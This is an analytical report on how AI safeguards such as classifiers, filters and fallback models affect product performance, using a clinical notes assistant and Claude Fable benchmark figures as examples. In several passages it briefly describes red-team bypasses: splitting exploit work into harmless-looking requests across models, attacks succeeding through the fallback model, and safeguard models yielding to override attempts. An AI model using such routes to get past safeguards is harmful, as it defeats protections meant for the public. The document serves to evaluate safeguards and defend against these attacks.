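| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The scores for judging every policy correctly are low partly because the model had to apply several policies to each text, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. If a model judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all five right only 47% of the time.

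F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful cases that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model with 93% precision and 70% recall has the same F1 (80%) as one with 80% precision and 80% recall, but it misses 30% of the cases it should catch instead of 20%. Builders therefore need to know a model's recall on their own policy, not just its F1. The smaller model did about as well as the larger one on these two sets, so it is sensible to try first.

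OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these models. The models are also slow and expensive to run on everything, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner while the user is already reading the answer. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches.

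A patient's message could also contain instructions aimed at the safeguard model. In a chat test where a user tried to override the system's instructions, the 20-billion-parameter model resisted only 51% of the time, and the larger one 73%. OpenAI does not recommend these models for chat, so the result only suggests that they might also be vulnerable as classifiers. The notes company should include such messages in its own tests.

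#### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects possible child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. Vetted organisations can use it for free through OpenAI's API. The notes company would need a classifier like this only if it accepted pictures, for example in a chat where parents send photos of a child's rash.

OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A flagged image would so be about twice as likely to show abuse (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9). Reviewers at fal, an early tester, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. SafetyKit, another tester, found that the classifier detected 90%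 of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children.

The classifier caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported, according to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Its miss rate for Black children was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as high as for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, and point out that developers of rival classifiers have not published such figures, so nobody can tell whether those classifiers do better.

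ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. ROOST makes free safety software and was a launch partner, and Camille François, who works there, co-wrote the article by Rodriguez and colleagues. The praise in both sources is therefore less independent than the figures they report.

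To get access to the classifier, a builder must be able to review flagged images and report abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. ROOST offers a free tool, Coop, for both tasks, but the builder still has to find and support trained reviewers.

Testing is difficult too. Possessing abuse images is a crime in most countries, so the notes company cannot collect its own set to measure what the classifier misses and has to rely on OpenAI's figures. It can measure false positives by running the classifier on lawful clinical photographs, and should do so before launch, because a false report could put an innocent parent under investigation. The 72% from fal would not apply to a hospital, where abuse images should be far rarer and most flags could be false.

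### How much a second filter adds

Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. If the company adds another filter with the same error rates, and the two make their mistakes independently, a harmful request gets through only when both miss it:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

A harmless request has to pass both, so the share wrongly blocked is

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396, or 3.96%.

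A third independent filter would reduce misses to 0.1% and raise wrongful blocks to 5.88%. It would stop 9 more of every thousand harmful requests, but it would also block about 19 more of every thousand harmless ones. Since harmless requests are far more common, a third filter is worth adding only to prevent serious harm.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
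| One filter | 10% | 2% |
| Two independent filters, either can block | 1% | 3.96% |
| Two filters that make the same mistakes | 10% | 2% |
| Two independent filters, both must flag | 19% | 0.04% |

Requiring both filters to flag a request interrupts doctors less often but lets more harm through. Roughly the same thing happens when a small classifier selects which requests go to a larger model, because the larger model never checks the harmful requests that the classifier misses. The classifier should therefore be set to miss very few. If it misses 1% of harmful requests and the model misses 10% of those it receives, together they miss 10.9%, barely more than the model would miss alone.

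#### Testing for overlap

Real filters seldom make independent mistakes. For example, a message in an unfamiliar language may get past both a keyword filter and a safeguard model. To measure how much their mistakes overlap, the company should run both on the same labelled examples with blocking switched off, so that each filter processes every example.

Suppose a keyword filter and a safeguard model each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful messages. If their mistakes were independent, about 10 messages would get past both, and chance could plausibly produce anywhere from 5 to 16. If 60 get past both, the combined system misses 6% of harmful messages instead of the expected 1%. The safeguard model catches 90% of harmful messages overall but only 40% of those the keyword filter misses, and the 40% is the benefit the company is paying for. With only 100 harmful messages, just one would be expected to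 get past both, which is too few for a useful test.

The company should repeat the comparison for each language and type of harm, since an average can hide a group of messages that both filters miss. It should also ask testers to look for messages that get past both, because attackers choose their requests deliberately.

Filters that use different information are less likely to fail together. Hash matching compares an image with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so it can't recognise new abuse images, but a classifier can. Combining two safeguard models fine-tuned from the same model family may help much less, even if each scores well alone.

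### The doctor's approval

Because the doctor heard the patient, her approval is the best protection against a note that is fluent but wrong. But if reviewing a draft takes one minute, reviewing 10,000 notes a day takes about 167 hours of doctors' time. The company can focus that time where errors do the most harm by requiring doctors to confirm drugs, doses, allergies and new diagnoses separately, and to sign once for everything else.

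Software checks can also weaken human approval, because people may read less carefully once software helps them. In a hypothetical example, doctors working alone miss 40% of serious errors. The company then adds highlighting that marks 30% of the errors, and the doctors correct all of those. If they read the unmarked text as carefully as before, 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of errors remain. But if they begin to trust unmarked text and miss 60% of the errors in it, 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% remain, slightly more than without highlighting.

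The company can test for this by planting errors in practice drafts and asking doctors to review them with and without highlighting. If doctors miss many more unmarked errors when highlighting is on, the company should improve or remove it.

### Error reports

Some errors will still reach the patient's record. A button beside each passage lets a doctor report an error in a few seconds, and patients who read their notes should have a way to report errors too. The software should attach the versions of the model and instructions to each report so that staff can reproduce the problem. The model's developer can't collect these reports, since it never learns that a plausible note was false. The company that builds the product has to pay people to read the reports and must protect the patient details in them.

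Reports alone undercount errors, but the company can estimate the total by comparing them with an audit. Suppose doctors reported 40 errors in a sample of 1,000 signed notes, and reviewers who had not seen those reports found 50, including 10 of the same ones. The reviewers therefore found a quarter of the errors that the doctors had reported. If they also found a quarter of the errors that the doctors had not reported, the sample contains about 200 errors, including about 120 that neither group found. The true total is probably higher, because both groups are likely to notice the same obvious errors.

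### Why a safe model can be part of an unsafe product

Providers often test a model's safety without the records, instructions and screens that a builder adds. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that evaluators should also study how these components affect one another. They call the accumulated effects a cascade.

One example is a workplace chatbot for mental-health support. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The software retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a crisis, which triggers an intervention plan, and a language model writes a reply suited to someone in crisis. The employee was only stressed, but the employer receives a formal report. The language model did what the plan required, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem.

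Something similar could happen in a clinic. The speech software transcribes "hypotension" (low blood pressure) as "hypertension" (high blood pressure). A search then finds the guidelines for hypertension, and the model writes a clear note consistent with both the transcript and the guidelines. The output check passes the note because it matches the transcript. This check can't catch errors in the transcript itself, so the company should sometimes compare notes with the original audio.

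Neumann and Singh also criticise tests that treat the finished product as a black box, since such tests may detect a harm without showing its source. A black-box test may be enough to decide whether to launch, because the hospital cares about the error rate in the finished notes. To fix an error or decide which supplier should, the company needs to examine the components. It can save each component's inputs and outputs, then replace one output at a time with a version that a person has corrected. If correcting the transcript removes the error, the speech software is the first component to check.

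Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical, because six components that can each be on or off give 2⁶ = 64 versions of the product. A reasonable compromise for a small company is to switch off each component on its own, which takes 6 tests, and then each pair, which takes another 15.

The paper reports no experiment, so it does not establish how often cascades cause harm. Its argument is still another reason to test the assembled product. The company should run those tests with the provider's filters and fallbacks switched on, as they will be for the hospital.

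### When the provider refuses or switches models

Even a well-designed product will occasionally send a harmless request that the provider's filters block. The company should decide in advance what the doctor will see when this happens.

| Event | What the product should do |
|---|---|
| The provider refuses to draft a note | Keep the recording and transcript, explain that no draft is available, and open a blank template |
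| A filter stops the draft partway | Remove the partial draft, or mark it as incomplete and prevent anyone from signing it |
| A fallback model writes the draft | Label the draft, record the model's name, and ask for a closer review |
| The service does not respond | Retry once, then treat it as a refusal |
| The provider blocks a reply in a patient chat | Show the clinic's number and emergency contacts, and alert a nurse if the patient may be in danger |

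A partial draft is the most dangerous of these because it can look finished. If a note ends just before the allergies, a reader may assume that the patient has none. The software should therefore check that the provider has marked the answer as complete and that every required field is present.

The product should not automatically reword a refused request until it gets through. The provider could reasonably treat that as an attempt to evade its filters and restrict the company's account. Sending the transcript to another provider is also risky unless the hospital has agreed to it and the company has tested the other model. Running an open-weight model on the company's own machines avoids sharing the data with anyone else, but someone has to maintain a model that may process only a few notes a day.

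A fallback's effect can be hard to see in overall figures. Suppose the usual model makes serious errors in 6% of the notes it writes, and the fallback in 9%. If the fallback writes 2% of all notes, the overall error rate rises only to 6.06%. At an infectious-disease clinic where it writes 40% of notes, the rate is 7.2%. The company should therefore count refusals, fallbacks and errors separately for each clinic.

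Some refusals will be correct, and the company must be able to act on those too. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* explains that OpenAI notifies a builder when one of its users tries to generate or upload child sexual abuse material, and gives the builder a chance to ban that user. If the builder does not deal with a persistent pattern of such attempts, OpenAI bans the builder. This is another reason the notes company should be able to trace each request to a login.

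## Measuring how much performance safeguards cost a product

The notes company has to run an experiment to find out how many good notes it will lose because of a safeguard, since it can't tell from the safeguard's design. The experiment has to keep the model the same and change only that safeguard.

### A procedure for builders

1. Fix the model version, the instructions and every setting except the safeguard under test. Run both versions in the same week, because a provider can retune its filters at any time.
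2. Collect tasks from the product's own use, with enough from each specialty to report separately, and a second set of harmful requests.
3. Run every task with the safeguard on and with it off. Repeat the runs, since a model's output varies.
4. Ask people who know the field to grade the results without telling them which version produced each one.
5. Compare the two versions task by task.

| Measure | What to count | Common mistake |
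|---|---|---|
| Success | Tasks that meet the product's own standard, such as notes without a serious error | Leaving blocked tasks out of the total |
| Wrongful blocks | Harmless tasks that the safeguard refused, diverted or cut short | Counting only outright refusals |
| Delay | The typical wait, and the wait in the slowest 5% of cases | Reporting only the average |
| Expense | Cost per usable note, including retries and staff time | Counting only the model's bill |
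| Harm prevented | Harmful test requests that get useful help, with the safeguard on and off | Treating every refusal as prevented harm |

Measuring success only on finished tasks can hide all of the performance lost to a safeguard. Suppose 940 of 1,000 notes (94%) are acceptable without a filter. The filter then blocks 50 notes, and 893 of the other 950 are acceptable. The success rate among finished notes is still 94%, but doctors receive 47 fewer good notes.

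Comparing task by task makes the experiment more precise. Suppose the company drafts notes from 1,000 recordings with and without its output check. It gets 900 acceptable notes without the check and 880 with it. For 32 recordings only the version without the check succeeds, and for 12 only the version with it does. If *b* and *c* are those two counts and *n* is the number of recordings, the approximate 95% margin of error for the difference is

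1.96 × √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*] / *n*.

The check therefore reduces performance by 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.3 points. If the company had used different recordings for each version, the margin would have been 2.7 points, and it could not have ruled out that the check had no effect on performance.

Safeguards often cost more in staff time than in computing. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At those prices, drafting an 800-token note from 6,000 tokens of instructions and transcript costs 8 cents. Having the same model check the draft against the transcript and return a short verdict adds about 6 cents. But if a doctor's time costs $2 a minute and the doctor needs five minutes to write a blocked note by hand, one wrongful block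 costs $10, as much as generating 125 drafts.

The company can run this experiment on its own safeguards, but it can't switch off the provider's. It can log every refusal and fallback, ask a doctor whether each request was harmless, and grade the notes the fallback model wrote. It still won't know how good the usual model's notes would have been. Only the provider, or a customer with trusted access, can run the full comparison.

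### The same model with and without its filters

Anthropic has published one such comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards, so a difference in their scores must come from the safeguards, the test conditions or chance. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 tasks in which a model works through a command line on problems such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models gives these results:

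| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Mythos 5 | 45% |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% |

In a footnote to its launch table, quoted by paddo, Anthropic attributes the 5.1-point gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) notes that Anthropic released more precise safeguards with the model and expects them to narrow the gap. The 55.8% figure may therefore understate the performance customers received from launch day.

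paddo argues that none of the tasks involve cybersecurity, which would make the whole gap a cost of false positives. That is likely for most of it, but the system card lists the subjects only as examples, and a task about something else can still include a step that looks like an attack.

The size of the gap is uncertain. A standard error is the typical amount by which a score would vary if someone repeated the test, and Anthropic gives 1.6 to 2 points for each model. The trial counts, 660 for Mythos 5.1 and 990 for Fable 5.1, imply about 1.9 and 1.6. The standard error of the difference is then

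√(1.9² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.5 points,

and the 95% margin is about 4.9. On these figures, the safeguards could have cost anything from almost nothing to 10 points. Since both versions attempted the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison should give a narrower range. Repeating 66 tasks many times says little about other tasks, however, so a builder should not treat five points as the general price of Fable's filters.

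Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. Fable 5 scored 44.5% on the public leaderboard, so two tests of the same product differed by almost as much.

The same experiment would work on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The result for 5.1 doesn't carry over, because the model has changed since.

### Tests that count an intervention as zero

The Terminal-Bench gap depends on what happened after a filter was triggered. In most of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, another model then finished the task, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity filters and Opus 5 for biology filters. In OSWorld 2.0, however, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 scored zero wherever a safeguard intervened. This benchmark has 108 tasks in which a model operates a computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Fable 5.1 still had the highest score for complete success, 41.7%, compared with 39.6% for Opus 5 and 36.1%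 for Fable 5.

On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows such as updating customer records, Fable 5 received a zero on each task where its safeguards intervened. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% overall and Fable 5 about 17%. Zeeb notes that the older model's zeros explain part of this gap, though they are unlikely to explain a large part. If the two models were equally capable, Fable 5's safeguards would have had to stop about 46% of the tasks to produce the whole gap, and ordinary sales and support work should not trigger a weapons or hacking filter that often.

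Scoring blocked tasks as zero lowers the overall score more on easy tests than on hard ones. If safeguards block 5% of tasks, the score falls by 1 point if the model would have passed 20% of the blocked tasks, and by 4.5 points if it would have passed 90% of them.

Published counts of how often filters intervened help readers put limits on how much the filters lowered a score, which the scores alone don't show. On Toolathlon, a test of office software and data tasks, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with its filters on for 324 trials. A fallback model completed all or part of 11 trials, and the filters ended four others, which counted as failures. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8%, and Opus 5 scored 80.6% without filters. The four failures explain at most 1.2 points of that 2.8-point difference. Fallback answers might explain the rest, or Opus 5 might be better at these tasks.

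### Why independent testers disagreed about Fable 5

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, outside testers had no access to Mythos 5, so they couldn't measure the model without its filters. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how they dealt with this.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, included answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, in Fable 5's score. About 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, went to Opus 4.8. The combined score was 64.9, the highest of any model.

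Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores. One included Opus 4.8's answers and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

| Test | With answers from Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On the science test, Fable 5 ranked second by one method and 94th by the other. Opus 4.8 earned 38% of the points, so it must have answered at least 38% of the questions.

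On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 had taken over, and 22.0% overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% overall.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the questions for 30 days. It later tested Fable 5.1, which scored 90% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns.

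Two testers could also ask "Fable 5" the same question and get answers from different systems, depending on how they reached the model. Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. The API returned a refusal for the same requests unless the tester had turned on the fallback.

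Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, which were the great majority. This is compatible with the 38% on the science test, because a test of graduate-level biology and chemistry contains far more of the requests that the filters target than most people's sessions do.

### Whether to score the model or the deployed system

The Batch argues that test scores are unsatisfactory with or without the filters, because the public can't use the unfiltered model and Anthropic can change the filtered system at any time.

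Someone assessing how dangerous a model would be if its filters failed needs results for the model alone, as does a researcher studying how fast abilities are improving. A company choosing a model for its product needs results for the deployed system. That system may change, which is a reason to date the results and repeat the test.

The deployed system's performance also depends on the builder's settings. If the notes company used the API and left the fallback off, its doctors would get the refusals, and the lower of Vals AI's scores would apply. A useful report gives both scores, the share of tasks the filters affected, what happened to those tasks, and the date of the test.

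Developers don't always separate results with safeguards from results without them. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. The card for the 5.1 models states which configuration each test used, but some comparisons still mix configurations. For example, a test of questions about US Treasury documents compares Fable 5.1 with its filters to Mythos 5 without them.

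### Calculating success with a fallback

If a product uses one main model and one fallback, its overall success rate is

*S* = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*,

where *q* is the share of requests that go to the fallback, *a* is the main model's success rate on the requests it answers, and *b* is the fallback's success rate on the ones it receives. With more models, each one's share is multiplied by its success rate on its own requests, and the results are added. Refused requests have a success rate of zero.

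The formula can also reveal inconsistent figures. The Batch reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam. With the two pass rates above, that gives

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%,

a point lower than the reported 22.0%. A share of about 15% would fit, so the 35% and the pass rates probably don't cover the same set of runs.

The cost of the safeguard is a different quantity:

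cost = *q* × (*m* − *b*),

where *m* is the success rate the main model would have had on the diverted requests. It is tempting to use *a* instead of *m*, because *a* is easy to measure. But a filter doesn't choose requests at random. If the diverted tasks are harder than the rest, the main model would have done worse on them too, and using *a* would exaggerate the cost.

With safeguards, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench. The filters must have diverted about a quarter of the trials if the fallback was 20 points worse than Fable on the diverted tasks, or about a tenth if it was 50 points worse. The provider could reduce the loss by using a better fallback or by diverting less, and it needs to know *q* to decide which would help more.

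#### What the average hides

Overall figures can hide a fallback's effect on one clinic, as well as the much larger effect of refusals. In this invented example, the notes company's usual model writes an acceptable note 94% of the time and the fallback 84%, regardless of the kind of clinic.

| | Share of notes | Flagged by the filter | Success with a fallback | Success if flagged notes are refused |
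|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious-disease clinics | 3% | 40% | 90.0% | 56.4% |
| All other clinics | 97% | 0.2% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| All notes | 100% | 1.4% | 93.9% | 92.7% |

With a fallback, the company-wide rate falls by about 0.1 points, and the rate at the infectious-disease clinics falls by 4 points. With refusals, the company-wide rate falls by just over 1 point, but those clinics lose nearly two-fifths of their notes.

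Vals AI's results follow the same pattern. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index by 0.22 points and the science score by almost 38. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. When *q* is close to 1, the success rate is about *b*, so a company that built a biology product on Fable 5 would in effect have been using Opus 4.8, regardless of Fable 5's leaderboard rank.

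The notes company should keep separate figures for each clinic and decide in advance the largest performance loss it will accept in any specialty. It may need to test more notes from small clinics than their share of traffic, because if only 3% of 1,000 test recordings come from infectious-disease clinics, it has just 30 recordings to judge them by.

### How small error rates add up over long tasks

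Many products call a model several times for each task, and any of those calls can trigger a filter. If each call has a false-positive rate *f* and the errors are independent, the chance that a task with *n* calls meets at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| False-positive rate per call | 5 calls | 20 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
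| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 86.6% |

A filter that wrongly interrupts 0.1% of calls will interrupt about 18% of tasks that need 200 calls. To interrupt fewer than 1% of those tasks, it could make a mistake on only about one call in 20,000. The notes assistant is less affected because it makes fewer calls per task. If it makes five calls per note, an error rate of 0.1% affects about 50 of a hospital group's 10,000 daily notes.

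The Toolathlon counts give a rough idea of real rates. Filters affected 15 of the 324 trials (4.6%), and a trial averaged about 24 turns, so the rate was roughly 0.2% per turn. If the same rate applied to 200-turn tasks, the filters would interrupt about a third of them.

Some safeguard interruptions damage a task much more than others. When Anthropic tested teams of Fable 5.1 agents on rebuilding computer programs, the fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of runs, but under 1% of all turns. A fallback that handles one step out of hundreds may do no harm, or it may make a mistake that the main model builds on. If the filter ends the task instead, all the earlier work can be lost. Builders of long-running agents should therefore save progress after each step and make sure a blocked step can go to a fallback or a person without restarting the task.

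False positives cluster within tasks, as they do within a clinic's conversations. Suppose the average rate is 0.1%, but all the errors fall in one field that accounts for one task in twenty, where the rate is 2% per call. At 200 calls per task, the safeguards interrupt only about 5% of all tasks, compared with 18% if the errors were spread evenly, but that 5% includes almost every task in the affected field. The company can check for this by counting interrupted tasks as well as flagged calls.

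### Wrongful blocks in security and medicine

A provider can measure false positives on real requests as well as invented ones. To test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from users of two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A language model then identified the purely defensive sessions, such as those spent writing secure code or patching a known flaw. Fable 5.1's filters blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's and Sonnet 5's did.

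Real traffic makes the test more realistic than a list of prompts written by researchers would, but the test still has gaps. The language model that sorted the sessions may use the same criteria as the filter for what looks defensive. The sample would also miss security staff who had already given up on Claude because it refused their requests.

Anthropic tested requests to find software flaws in two separate sets, one using source code and the other using compiled programs. It permits the first kind because defenders usually have the source code, and blocks the second because attackers often don't. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the blocked requests are harmless. A filter that blocks a harmless request of this kind is following the policy, so a provider that counts only departures from its policy would not record a false positive, although a security team that lost an afternoon's work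 would consider it one.

According to paddo, Anthropic reported that the new cybersecurity filters wrongly blocked 60% fewer requests, and that the biology filters triggered 85% less often on harmless questions, which Zeeb specifies were about medicine and elementary biology. A builder can't easily use these reductions without knowing the starting rate. If the old filter flagged 40% of an infectious-disease clinic's requests, an 85% reduction would leave 6%, which is still a daily nuisance. If it flagged 2%, the same reduction would leave only 0.3%.

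General medical tests suggest that using a fallback need not reduce performance much in medicine. HealthBench grades a model's answers in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by experts. Fable 5.1 scored 66.7% with its filters on and Opus 5 as the fallback, while Opus 5 alone scored 67.1%. If the two models are also equally good on the diverted questions, *m* − *b* is close to zero, and diverting a question barely lowers the expected score. On HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations written by doctors and includes documentation tasks, Fable 5.1 was slightly ahead, at 74.2% to 73.4%. Neither test isolates the effect of the filters, because Anthropic did not report Mythos 5.1's results on either one.

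Filters can also block many harmless requests even when the model itself rarely refuses them. Anthropic found that the 5.1 model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but ran that test without the production filters. The notes company should therefore send its harmless test requests through the full service and record whether the model or a filter caused each refusal.

Showing that a rate is low takes many requests. If none of *n* harmless requests is blocked, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that an infectious-disease clinic will lose fewer than one note in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 of that clinic's requests with none blocked.

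### Valuing the harm that a safeguard prevents

A safeguard's benefit is harder to measure than the loss in performance, though the same kind of experiment can measure part of the benefit. Anthropic sent harmful requests in seven languages to the 5.1 model, first with no system prompt and then with the one it uses on Claude.ai. The share of answers that assisted with harm fell from 5.3% to 0.5%.

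Some of that improvement may reduce the model's usefulness. Much of the model's weakness without instructions came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case it declined to name a dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many answers that discouraged drug use. A clinic that treats addiction might want such answers, so removing them could make a medical product less useful, even if it counts as preventing harm in a general chatbot.

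A fallback can also create risk. In one set of attacks on coding tasks that paddo describes, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable answered itself. With a stronger attacker, every successful attack came through the fallback, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself. paddo concludes that the fallback is the weakest part of the system. The comparison gives some support to that conclusion, but Fable may have received easier requests because the filter diverts the ones that look most dangerous. To settle the question, Anthropic would need to send the same attacks to Fable with the fallback switched off.

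The benefit of a block also depends on which other models an attacker can use. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside firms that tested Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to write working attacks on known software flaws. It never succeeded with Fable alone, but in four sessions it obtained a working attack by splitting the job into harmless-looking requests and using a second, weaker model for the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable. A test that grades one request at a time can't detect such a combination or account for the other models available to an attacker.

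The largest gap in these tests is that they count harmful answers without putting a value on them. Suppose a weapons filter wrongly blocks ten of the hospital group's notes a day, at $10 each, or $36,500 a year. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, the filter pays for itself by reducing the yearly chance of one by about 1 in 27,000. The notes company could not run an experiment that would detect a change that small. It can measure the $36,500 accurately, but the filter's benefit depends on a judgement about how many people would attempt an attack, how far the model would help them, and how much a life is worth.

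The company also pays the $36,500 itself, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never use its product. A filter could therefore be worth having even if it is unprofitable for the company.

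## Changing safeguards after products depend on the model

A change to the provider's safeguards can break a product even when its builder has changed nothing. If the provider tightens a filter so that it blocks discussions of overdoses, the notes company's software will receive refusals where it used to receive drafts. If the provider switches to a different fallback model, the drafts may arrive with their headings in another order, and the program that files them in the hospital's records may reject them.

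Loosening a filter can also cause problems. Suppose the notes company relies on the provider to stop anyone with a stolen login from getting help with hacking. If the provider starts allowing some of those requests, the product will no longer block them, because the company never built its own safeguard.

### Why a fixed model version is not enough

Builders usually protect themselves by pinning a version, which means requesting one exact release of a model instead of the latest. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model ID never change, and an updated model gets a new ID. (Some older Claude models also have short aliases that point to the newest release, so using an alias doesn't pin the weights.) But Anthropic can still change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a pinned model. It expects these updates to cause only minor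 differences, and says one is the most likely cause if a stable model starts behaving oddly.

Moving to a newer model can also cause a harmless instruction to be blocked. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a classifier that refuses requests for the model to include its internal reasoning in its answer. The notes company might have told an older model to fill in a "reasoning" field before each diagnosis, to help doctors check the diagnosis. The same instruction could now trigger a refusal. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the company would have to rewrite the instruction.

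### Claude Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that day. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it aimed to reduce false positives later. Builders therefore knew from the start that the safeguards would change, but they didn't know when.

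Complaints soon led Anthropic to change the safeguard that silently weakened Fable's help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic had estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). It then told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

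#### The withdrawal

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter containing the order, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

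Builders had no time to prepare. Vercel, which offers developers many companies' models through one gateway, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and told them it did not know if or when access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected that every other model it tested, including the older Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it reported that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so the public evidence about how serious the bypass was comes mostly from one side.

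#### The return and later updates

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* also reported. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A programming product that worked well on 11 June could therefore get more refusals or fallback answers in July with the same model and code. Anthropic restored access on its own platforms first and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft as quickly as possible, so customers of those resellers could not count on regaining access on the same date.

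On 7 August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and professional research with possible harmful uses. Fable could now help more with clinical tasks, but requests about virology and toxicology still went to a fallback model, by then Opus 5.

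This was a large change, even though the model's weights had stayed the same. A clinic that received many fallback drafts in July might have received mostly Fable's own drafts by mid-August. The notes would probably have improved, but the company's July error rates would no longer have applied to them.

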